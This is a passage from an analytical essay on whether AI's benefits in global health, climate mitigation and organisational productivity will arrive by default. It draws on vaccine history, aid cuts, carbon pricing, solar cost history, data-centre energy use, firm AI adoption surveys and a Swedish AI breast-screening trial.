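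Vaccines can be an excellent investment even for people who can't afford to buy them. The Center for Global Development cites savings of $16 in healthcare costs and lost work for every dollar developing countries spend on vaccination. But those savings arrive over decades and many of them go to employers and governments, so a family with little cash can't borrow against them.

### Smallpox eradication

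Delivering the smallpox vaccine worldwide is the clearest example of work that no market would have organised. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the United States had its last outbreak in 1949. Yet in 1967 smallpox was still endemic in about 30 countries and infected at least 10 million people a year. WHO began an intensified campaign that year, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

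The smallpox campaign used a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a simple forked needle that volunteers could learn to use quickly. Its most important change was to search for cases and vaccinate the people around each one, instead of trying to vaccinate everyone. This required a reporting system in every affected country and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. It cost about $300 million in total, and rich countries soon saved more than that by stopping vaccination of their own people.

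Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash made cases obvious, and one dose of vaccine gave good protection. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and aimed to finish by 2000, but polio often spreads without symptoms and still circulates. Amodei expects AI to help such campaigns through better models of how diseases spread and better logistics. These would help planners choose where to send teams, though fighting and distrust of vaccinators have caused many of polio's worst setbacks.

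### Aid cuts in 2025 and 2026

A new vaccine that Gavi would routinely buy arrives by default only while donors keep funding Gavi, and in 2025 they began to withdraw the money.

The United States froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed its aid agency, USAID, that July. Britain, France and Germany also cut their aid budgets. In *Financing Global Health 2025*, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that international health aid fell by 21% in one year, to $39 billion. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, had sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and planned for about $10 billion instead. The US Congress limited the damage by approving about $9.4 billion for global health in 2026, far more than the administration had requested. However, the administration has not always spent what Congress approves.

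The cuts partly offset progress on HIV. UNAIDS, the United Nations HIV programme, reported that an estimated 2.5 million people who had used preventive HIV drugs in 2024 lost access to them in 2025. That is more than the 2 million people the first lenacapavir plan would reach in three years.

Estimates of future deaths are much less certain. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet*) projected that the American cuts could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. They assumed that the cuts last and that other funders don't replace the money. Some governments, including Nigeria's and South Africa's, have already added their own money. The United States has also begun signing agreements under which African governments take over more of the cost. Those agreements could produce a sturdier system if governments have time to prepare, but some clinics may close before the new money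 arrives.

### Could half the benefits arrive within ten years?

Amodei thinks half of AI's health benefits might reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, but he doesn't say how he would measure that half. If he means reaching half of the people who need a product, the record is discouraging. HIV treatment first reached half of all people living with the virus in 2016, 20 years after rich countries adopted combination therapy. The hepatitis B vaccine took more than 20 years to reach half of the world's infants, and the pneumococcal vaccine took about 20, even with its advance market commitment.

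Those delays were measured from when a product was ready, whereas Amodei's window opens when powerful AI arrives, so it also has to cover discovery and trials. Delivery would have to be several times faster than in any of these cases. The lenacapavir rollout suggests that companies and donors can remove the first years of delay by arranging licences and purchases before approval. It hasn't yet shown that they can shorten the much longer time it takes to get from the first clinics to half of the people at risk.

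Better products could make that climb easier. Amodei points out that a single-dose malaria vaccine would be far simpler to deliver, and that some methods avoid treating people one by one. Scientists can release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from spreading disease. They might also use gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A few releases could then replace millions of clinic visits. But mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's release affects neighbours that never agreed to it, and even preliminary work needs political consent. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government shut down a research project working towards gene drives, days after the project had released genetically modified mosquitoes that didn't yet contain one.

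## Climate change

Climate change is the hardest test of the payment condition. A donor who wants to help malaria patients knows who they are, but keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) out of the air benefits everyone alive and everyone born later, and no company can bill them for it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of CO2 does about $190 of damage worldwide. If a factory could avoid 50,000 tonnes a year at a cost of $3 million, the world would gain $9.5 million, so the cut would be well worth making. But a country that suffers 1% of the damage would gain only $95,000, and the factory's owner would gain almost nothing.

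Amodei expects AI to improve clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. AI can also help people cope with a warmer climate, for example through monsoon forecasts for farmers, but that leaves emissions unchanged.

| What AI does | Example | Who would pay | Arrives by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the user's own energy bill | Software that adjusts an office's heating and cooling | The user, to save money | Mostly |
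| Makes clean technology cheaper | A battery that stores more energy for the same price | Companies that expect to sell it | Partly |
| Cuts emissions at a cost to the emitter | Equipment that captures CO2 at a cement works | Nobody, without a law or subsidy | No |

Software that controls heating and cooling can save around 10% of a building's energy, according to *AI and climate change*, part of a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency. An owner who spends $200,000 a year on energy would save about $20,000, which is a reason to want the software even without any interest in the climate.

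Cheaper clean technology is a mixed case because a company can patent a better battery, but rivals will learn from it, and the size of the market depends partly on climate policy. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection of the structures in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Someone still has to make and test the promising ones, as with drugs.

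Cement plants have the worst prospects for cutting emissions. More than half of cement's emissions come from the chemistry of heating limestone, so clean electricity can't eliminate them. A company that captures the CO2 has to pay for the equipment, but the cement it sells is the same as its rivals'.

### What a carbon price changes

A carbon price charges emitters for each tonne, either through a tax or through permits that companies buy and sell. Imagine that the factory in the earlier example makes its heat with gas for $10 million a year, and could use clean electricity instead for $13 million. It will switch when:

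cost of clean heat < cost of gas heat + carbon price × tonnes emitted

The gap is $3 million and the factory emits 50,000 tonnes, so the two options cost the same at $60 a tonne.

| Carbon price per tonne | Yearly cost of gas heat | Fall in the cost of clean heat needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | 23% |
| $30 | $11.5 million | 12% |
| $60 | $13 million | None |
| $80 | $14 million | None (clean heat is already $1 million cheaper) |

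At this factory, a 23% fall in the cost of clean heat has the same effect as a carbon price of $60. If AI helps engineers achieve that, the factory needs no climate policy to switch to clean heat.

Two complications make it harder for clean heat to replace gas on cost alone. First, the factory may already own its gas boiler. If $2 million of the $10 million was the yearly cost of buying the boiler, the factory can't recover that money by switching, so the cost of clean heat has to fall by 38% to match the remaining $8 million. Second, gas gets cheaper as other factories stop buying it. If that saves this factory another $1 million, the cost of clean heat has to fall by 46%. The carbon price needed also rises, to $120 a tonne, but a government can choose to set that price, while nobody can guarantee the inventions that would make clean heat cheap enough without it.

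A carbon price quickly reduced coal use in Britain's power stations. The government added its own charge to the European price in 2013 and raised it to £18 a tonne by 2015. Coal plants emit more than twice as much CO2 as gas plants for the same electricity, so they lost business, and coal's share of British electricity fell from 39% in 2012 to 9% in 2016. Cheap gas and air-pollution rules also helped, as did the fact that the gas plants were already built.

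Results elsewhere are usually smaller. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues reviewed evaluations of carbon-pricing schemes in 2024 and found emissions cuts of 5% to 21%, or 4% to 15% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The World Bank counted 28% of global emissions under a carbon price in 2025, often at a low rate. Carbon prices are also easy to repeal, because voters notice the cost and can't see the benefit. Australia abolished its scheme in 2014, and Canada ended its charge on household fuel in 2025.

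### Estimates of what AI could save

The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could cut CO2 emissions from industry, transport and buildings by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 4% of the 35 billion tonnes that the world emitted by burning fuel in 2024. The estimate excludes any discoveries that AI might make and assumes that companies adopt the applications widely. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure this adoption. The agency thinks the effect could be marginal even in 2035 without better data, skills and rules.

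A year later, little had changed. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of the IEA's 2026 update, estimates that AI could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to using AI. Open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, so developers often can't get the data they need. IEA staff also reported in RiEnergia that only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups had gone to companies with an AI focus.

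Most of these savings would pay for themselves, so the lack of a carbon price is not the main obstacle. A carbon price would make them more profitable, but it wouldn't train engineers or make utilities' records available.

Stern and colleagues are much more optimistic. They estimate that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year in three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's greenhouse gases.

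| Sector | Cut in 2035, million tonnes a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1,800 | AI gets up to 20% more electricity from the same solar and wind capacity |
| Meat and dairy | 900–3,000 | AI improves the taste of alternative proteins and perhaps their price, raising their market share from 8–14% to between 18% and 50% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 500–600 | AI makes shared travel more popular and electric cars cheaper |

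To make these forecasts, they rated each technology on affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, using five colours from dark green to dark red. They converted the ratings into market shares using S-shaped curves based on how similar technologies had spread. Then they judged how much AI would improve each rating by 2035. The reasoning is easy to follow, but the forecasts depend heavily on those judgements.

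The electricity figure looks too high. Better forecasts don't increase the wind, so much of the gain would have to come from using power that grids now leave unused, and most grids leave far less than a fifth unused. If AI raised output by 5% instead of 20%, the saving would be closer to 450 million tonnes. At the top of the range, more than half of the total comes from people replacing meat and dairy with alternatives that don't yet taste as good or cost as little.

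The comparison scenario also assumes that governments keep their announced climate pledges, so the forecast estimates AI's effect on top of a good deal of coordination. Stern and colleagues argue that market forces alone may not be enough, and they recommend public research money and an "active state" to direct AI towards tackling climate change.

### Data centres and the rebound effect

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. It projects that their emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. AI would have to achieve a quarter of the 1,400 million tonnes of potential savings to offset those emissions. This slightly overstates what AI must offset, because data centres also do a lot of other work. But the IEA's figures leave out emissions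 from making the chips and the buildings' steel and cement, as e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* points out.

Stern and colleagues allow for a larger increase in emissions from data centres, of 400 to 1,600 million tonnes, partly because they assume that electricity gets no cleaner. The potential savings still exceed the emissions in both sets of estimates, but companies are already building the data centres, while most of the savings depend on decisions that other people have yet to make.

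Savings may also shrink through the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper to use. If a car needs half as much fuel per kilometre, its owner may drive 20% further. Fuel use then falls by 40% instead of 50%. The IEA gives the example of self-driving cars, which could attract people away from buses and trains.

AI's own electricity use shows that total consumption can rise even as efficiency improves rapidly. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year recently, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If every task had become exactly ten times more efficient that year, these data centres would have done 15 times as much work. Much of the growth in electricity use came from new uses, such as agents and video, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than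 a simple text answer. Some of those uses would have appeared without the efficiency gains, so the gains did not cause all of the growth.

Paul Brockway and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency improvements. If it cancelled half of the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes of emissions savings, the remaining 700 million would still be twice the projected emissions of data centres. The IEA also estimates that economic growth driven by AI could add 1% to 4% to world energy demand in 2035, about as much as AI's potential savings would remove.

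A carbon price limits rebound because it keeps pollution expensive even when a machine needs less fuel. Clean power limits the damage from rebound, since extra driving does much less harm if the car runs on solar electricity.

### How solar power became cheap

The price of solar panels fell from more than $100 per watt of capacity in 1976, in today's money, to roughly 10 cents by 2024. Governments paid for much of what made this happen, though many people cite the drop as proof that clean technology gets cheap by itself.

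Bell Labs, the research arm of an American telephone company, built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Solar power was far too expensive for ordinary use, so the US space programme became an important early customer. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019), by the energy scholar Gregory Nemet, describes how the US, Japan and Germany then supported the technology in turn. The US government paid for research and bought panels in the 1970s, until it lost interest. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. In 2000 Germany guaranteed panel owners about 51 euro cents for each kilowatt-hour they supplied, for 20 years. This was more than ten times the wholesale price of electricity, and German households and businesses paid for it through their electricity bills.

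Chinese entrepreneurs built solar panel factories to supply the German market, using equipment from Western suppliers and skills that some had learned in Australia. Chinese local governments and state banks helped with land and loans. When European demand weakened, China introduced its own subsidy in 2011. Several German manufacturers went bankrupt, and China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels.

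In a 2006 study, Nemet attributed 43% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, 30% to more efficient panels and 12% to cheaper silicon. Nemet found that little of the fall came from workers and managers getting better with practice.

Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik studied a longer period, from 1980 to 2012, in which solar panel costs fell by about 97%. They found that public and private research together contributed most to the decline, and economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. Learning by doing had a much smaller effect. They credited policies that enlarged the market with about 60% of the whole decline, because those policies gave companies a reason to do research and build bigger factories.

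Neither study calculates separate percentages for Germany and China, and doing so would be hard. German subsidies bought more panels because of Chinese factories, which would have had few customers without the subsidies. With neither the subsidies nor the factories, solar power might still have become cheap, but probably decades later.

AI could reduce the subsidy a new clean technology needs to compete with fossil fuels. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total capacity ever made has doubled. A new technology that improves at the same rate but starts at three times the price of its fossil-fuel rival needs five doublings to catch up, so someone has to keep buying it at a higher price until the total capacity made reaches 32 times its starting level. If AI designs a version that starts at one and a half times the rival's price, two doublings are enough, and the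 total only has to reach four times its starting level. The subsidy would be far smaller, but someone would still have to pay it.

### Grid connections and permits

Solar panels are now so cheap that other costs often decide whether anyone builds a solar farm. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, by the end of 2024 developers in the United States had asked to connect nearly 2,300 gigawatts of power plants and batteries to the grid. That is more than the capacity of all the power plants already operating there. Projects finished in recent years had typically waited about five years, and developers built only 13% of the capacity they had requested between 2000 and 2019. Many requests were speculative, but the delays also stop good projects.

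The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could free up 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines by tracking how much electricity each line can safely carry. But building new lines still requires landowners and officials to agree, and planners to decide who pays. Some data-centre developers are burning gas on site instead of waiting for grid power. The IEA thinks such plants could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States.

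On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law meant to speed up energy permitting. It limits environmental reviews and lawsuits, protects existing permits, and gives the federal government more power to approve large transmission lines (Geman, 2026, *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*). Renewable energy companies and the fossil fuel industry supported it, but many environmental groups opposed it because it could also make gas pipelines easier to build. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects a dispute over where the new investment goes, since Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write the law, wants more renewable energy and Trump has not been keen on it.

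Faster permits help whichever projects are profitable, so their effect on emissions depends on which energy source is cheapest. They probably favour solar power in sunny states and gas where a data centre needs power all night.

In poor countries, the cost of borrowing can matter more than permits. A solar farm that costs $1 million and lasts 25 years needs about $64,000 a year to repay its lenders at 4% interest, but $127,000 at 12%. Even with identical sunlight and panels, the electricity costs nearly twice as much at the higher rate. Stern and colleagues note that Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean energy investment in 2023. They think AI could lower interest rates by giving lenders better information about risk, but AI can't remove the risk that a currency collapses or a state utility fails to pay.

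### Could cheap technology be enough?

Recent years have been encouraging for people who believe technology can solve climate change. In 2025 solar power met the largest share of growth in world energy demand, the first time a modern renewable source had done so, according to the IEA. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, largely because homes and businesses wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Gas Outlook reported that by late 2025 China's emissions had been flat for 18 months. In its latest forecasts, the IEA says global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025 and expects renewables to become the world's largest energy source by the early 2040s (Evans, 2026).

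Adopting cheap clean technology also takes less political agreement than setting a carbon price. The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz disrupted oil and gas supplies and pushed countries towards electricity for energy security. A government that doesn't care about the climate may still want solar panels and electric cars. If AI made storage, clean steel and synthetic fuels cheap as well, they could spread through the same self-interest.

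Economic theory gives this view some support. In a 2012 paper, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed that if clean and dirty technologies are close enough substitutes, governments may need to intervene only temporarily. Research subsidies and a carbon tax redirect inventors toward clean technology, and once it overtakes dirty technology, companies keep improving it for profit. Solar power looks like an example. But governments still have to act first, and the theory applies less well where the clean option is a poor substitute, as for long flights.

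The main difficulty is time, because CO2 stays in the air for centuries and the world keeps warming until net emissions fall close to zero. A peak in emissions only means that warming has stopped accelerating. Oil, gas and coal use all rose in 2025. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, reports that fossil fuel demand falls only gradually in four of the IEA's five scenarios. A year earlier, the agency had estimated 2.9°C of warming by 2100 if governments abandoned the policies they had announced, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*. Elsayed-Ali (2025) argues that even a breakthrough in fusion would not resolve the economic and political conflicts that already slow existing technologies.

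### Carbon removal

Carbon removal means taking CO2 out of the air and storing it for a long time. Most plans for limiting warming need billions of tonnes of it a year by mid-century, to offset emissions from farming, aviation and other sources that are hard to eliminate. Deliberate planting and management of forests already removes about 2 billion tonnes a year. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, removed only about 1.3 million tonnes a year in the early 2020s, about as much as the world emits from burning fuel in 20 minutes.

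Filtering CO2 from the air and burying it costs several hundred dollars a tonne or more. AI might reduce that by finding materials that absorb CO2 and release it with less heat. Lower prices help solar power spread because buyers who need electricity will choose a solar farm over a gas plant once it is cheaper. But people who pay for carbon removal get no product they can use, so at any price it competes with doing nothing, which is free. At $100 a tonne, removing 5 billion tonnes a year would cost $500 billion.

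A few companies buy carbon removal anyway. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others promised $925 million through Frontier, an advance market commitment modelled on the one for pneumococcal vaccines. At $100 a tonne, that would pay to remove about 9 million tonnes, or a little over two hours of the world's fossil fuel emissions. Microsoft has bought far more removal than anyone else, so the industry depends on its goodwill.

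Some methods of removing CO2 have private customers because they bring a second benefit, which machines that bury CO2 do not. Farmers can spread crushed volcanic rock on their fields, where it reacts with CO2 from the air and improves the soil. In an American trial published in 2024, maize and soybean yields rose by 12% to 16%. If AI helped farmers choose the right rock and fields, some removal could arrive by default as a side effect of better harvests.

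Governments have begun to supply the missing demand for carbon removal. Sweden agreed in 2025 to pay a Stockholm energy company up to 20 billion kronor, about $2 billion, over 15 years to capture and bury CO2 from a plant that burns wood waste. The United States offers a tax credit of $180 for each tonne of CO2 that a company takes from the air and stores underground. A company that spends $600 a tonne loses $420 after the credit. If AI helped bring the cost down to $100, the company would make $80 a tonne and have a reason to build as many plants as it could while the credit lasted.

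## Why organisations are slow to adopt what works

Organisations can fail to adopt a technology even when it works and is easy to buy, as with energy-saving software. A factory owner in 1900 could easily buy an electric motor but gained little from it without rebuilding the factory, and most owners waited decades to do that.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

The economic historian Paul David made the electric motor the standard example of slow adoption. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows beside the shafts, even if the work would have flowed better in another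 order.

Manufacturers probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, many factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The largest gains came when every machine had its own motor, because owners could then take down the shafts and arrange the machines in the order the work was done.

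Saving energy was a small part of the benefit of electric drive. Fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of a product, so using 25% less coal lowered the total cost by less than 1%. But in 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker said factories with electric drive often produced 20% to 30% more with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so his figures may be too high.

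Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old factories still working well enough that it didn't pay to tear them down just to save on shafts and belts. Electricity from central power stations also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

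In the 1920s, firms built new single-storey factories designed around electric motors. For the previous three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. From 1919 to 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. But electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to get more from each worker.

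### Steam and computers

Crafts (2003) estimates in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam power took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity, compared with about 40 for electricity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam engines still made up only about 1.5% of Britain's capital in 1830, according to the same paper.

Steam power spread slowly mainly because early engines burned so much coal that many owners were right to keep their water wheels. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-19th century could do with 5. AI models are improving far faster than steam engines did, so firms should wait less time for a technology that is good enough, but they may not reorganise any faster once they have it.

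In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, but the boom lasted only about a decade. Crafts thinks people had expected too much. Computers and communications equipment added about 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added to Britain's.

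### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers another explanation, based on what statisticians leave out. When a firm buys a computer, its accounts record an investment. If its staff then spend a year redesigning their work around it, they also create something valuable, but the accounts mostly record the cost of their time.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers and assigns 10 of them to redesign its work for two years.

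| Period | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Recorded output a year | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| During the redesign | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | $11 million | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% during the redesign, although the staff are working as well as ever and creating perhaps $1 million a year of improvements that nobody records. It then rises by 22% from its low point, which exaggerates the gain. Some of the extra $1 million a year is an ordinary return on the $2 million that the firm put into the redesign, or $300,000 if a normal return is 15%. On a graph, the fall and rise in measured productivity look roughly like a letter J.

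Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. If a firm's market value rises by $3 for each $1 of computer equipment it buys, they infer that investors also value the firm's training and redesign at about $2. They calculate that counting the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. Share prices also reflect monopoly power and optimism, so they may be counting some of both as hidden investment.

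The J-curve can also become an excuse for a failing redesign, because a redesign that fails causes the same initial dip in productivity as one that will succeed. American factories that adopted AI early tended to lose productivity at first. The survivors later grew faster than other factories, but that comparison leaves out the early adopters that closed.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as electricity did. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through the economy. Each step separately limits how fast AI can spread. A company may get a better model every few months and still change its procedures only every few years. They therefore expect transformative economic effects to take decades.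 They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect organisations to be slow to adopt even AI far more advanced than today's. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, improving a model doesn't change a hospital's insurance policy.

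In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more emphasis on removing the obstacles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's benefits. They still think people and organisations will set the pace, but they criticise anyone who treats existing professions and rules as fixed. When someone finds a bottleneck, such as slow clinical trials, they think the next step is to work out how to widen it. On this view, many of AI's benefits would arrive by default but late, and governments could bring them forward by reforming institutions.

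### The case for faster adoption

People have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of American adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% to 50% between August 2024 and November 2025, and the share of workers using it on the job rose from 33% to 41%. People already had the phones, computers and internet connections they needed, so they didn't have to wait for new infrastructure as factories had to wait for power stations.

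The gains to households may also be large. In the Atlanta Fed's *The Economic Value of Generative AI* (2026), UCLA economist Gregor Schubert described a study of web browsing. People who started using ChatGPT spent more time on games, streaming and social media, but about as much as before on online chores such as planning trips. They mostly used ChatGPT while doing those chores, so Schubert and his co-authors infer that it helped them get more done in the same time. They estimate an efficiency gain of 75% to 175%, which would cut an hour of chores to between 22 and 34 minutes. Schubert warns that the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Such gains don't show up in national income, so official figures could miss much of the benefit AI has already brought people.

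AI agents might also speed up the reorganisation. An agent can trace how an office handles invoices, rewrite the software and prepare the training material, whereas a motor couldn't redesign a factory. If most of the hidden investment in the J-curve is this kind of work, it should get cheaper as agents improve. New firms can also build their work around agents from the start and take customers from firms that don't change.

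Agents will help less when the delay comes from disagreement or fear of blame. Someone still has to decide which department shrinks, who may see confidential records, and who answers for mistakes. Schubert found that when companies tell investors about putting generative AI to use, they most often mention outside vendors and consultants, computing equipment, their own AI models, and preparing data. Agents could do much of the data preparation, but they can't make two departments agree to share the data.

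### What firms report

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the early results, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives later ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the results down by firm size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries.

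| Who | What counts as use | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 10% (late 2025) |
| US businesses | AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | AI in any business function | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |
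| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any current use of AI | No comparable figure | 69% (around the end of 2025) |

The gap between 25% and 69% is smaller than it looks. The Census Bureau counts each business once, so a café with two employees has the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of businesses used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but these businesses had 32% of the employees. The wording of the question also matters, although a recent change seems to have made little difference to the answers so far. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence".

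By these figures, AI is spreading through firms several times faster than electric motors did, but they measure AI adoption more loosely. The figures for motors measure how much of the machinery ran on electricity, whereas a business that used a chatbot once in the past two weeks counts as a user of AI. More than half of the businesses that used AI in the Census study did so in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of American businesses saw no effect on headcount from AI over six months. If many firms had rebuilt their work around AI, more of them would probably have changed their staffing. Many firms seem to have added AI without reorganising their work, as the Taftville mill did when it attached a new motor to its old shafts.

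Evidence of productivity gains is also modest so far. In the four-country survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies that used AI more did not consistently earn more revenue per employee. Some studies are more positive. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organisations, lists one that found labour productivity about 4% higher in European and American firms that adopted AI, with the gains concentrated in large firms. Another, by Chen and Stratton, used records of 200 million work events and found moderate gains from AI coding tools without any loss of quality.

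Executives expect more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%. American executives predict 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year, which is close to what computers and communications equipment were adding when Solow couldn't find their effect in the statistics. So even if the executives are right, the effect of AI could be hard to see. American productivity rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is about its average since 1947.

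So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been right about reorganisation, and their critics have been right about first use. The idea that agents will reorganise firms hasn't been tested fairly, because most of these productivity studies cover years when agents could do much less. If agents do reorganise firms, the share of businesses using AI in many functions should rise sharply over the next year or two.

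### Breast screening in Sweden

A firm that redesigns its work usually keeps much of the gain. But in many services, one person decides whether to use a technology and someone else benefits. Breast screening is a good example because the evidence that AI helps is strong.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, half had their scans read with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk. Two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores, and one read the rest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026, The Lancet) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not produce more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

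Out of 1,000 cancers, screening with AI would catch 805 instead of 738. But most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, about 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 12%, which could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to do harm, and the trial didn't measure deaths. There is still a good case for using the software, since it did at least as well as a second radiologist and saved a lot of time.

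How quickly the software spreads will depend partly on who pays for reading the scans. A Swedish region employs both of the radiologists who read each scan, so it saves money when one of them can do other work. Most American clinics use only one radiologist per scan, so they have no second reading to cut, and the software is mainly an extra cost unless an insurer or the patient pays for it.

Payment can also spread a technology that doesn't work. In the early 2000s, Medicare began paying American clinics extra to use an older kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. By 2008 clinics used it for about three-quarters of screening mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists detected 85% of cancers with the software and 87% without it. An insurer that pays for results like those of the Swedish trial would avoid this mistake, but it would have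 to keep checking the results as the software and the scanners change.

Liability may discourage doctors from using AI even when the software is accurate. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in an imaginary case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, but 73% did so when AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A doctor who buys the software creates a record of every warning they overrule. If AI replaces the second reader, the remaining radiologist may also take the blame alone. A health service could reduce this fear by agreeing in advance to cover doctors who follow an approved procedure.

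Staff shortages make adoption more attractive. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed in 2024, so few have reason to fear that software will put them out of work. But radiologists who are paid per scan would lose income if software reduced the number they read. Some countries also require two doctors to read every screening scan. Hospitals there can't replace one of the doctors with software until the rules change, however good the evidence is.

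Health care isn't unusually reluctant to use AI in general. In the Census survey for early October 2026, 27.6% of health and social care businesses used it, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Nursing homes and other residential care, however, used it about half as much as doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Much of this use may be for paperwork. A doctor who buys software to write up notes gets home earlier, so the person who decides to buy it also benefits from it.

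### When resistance protects the public

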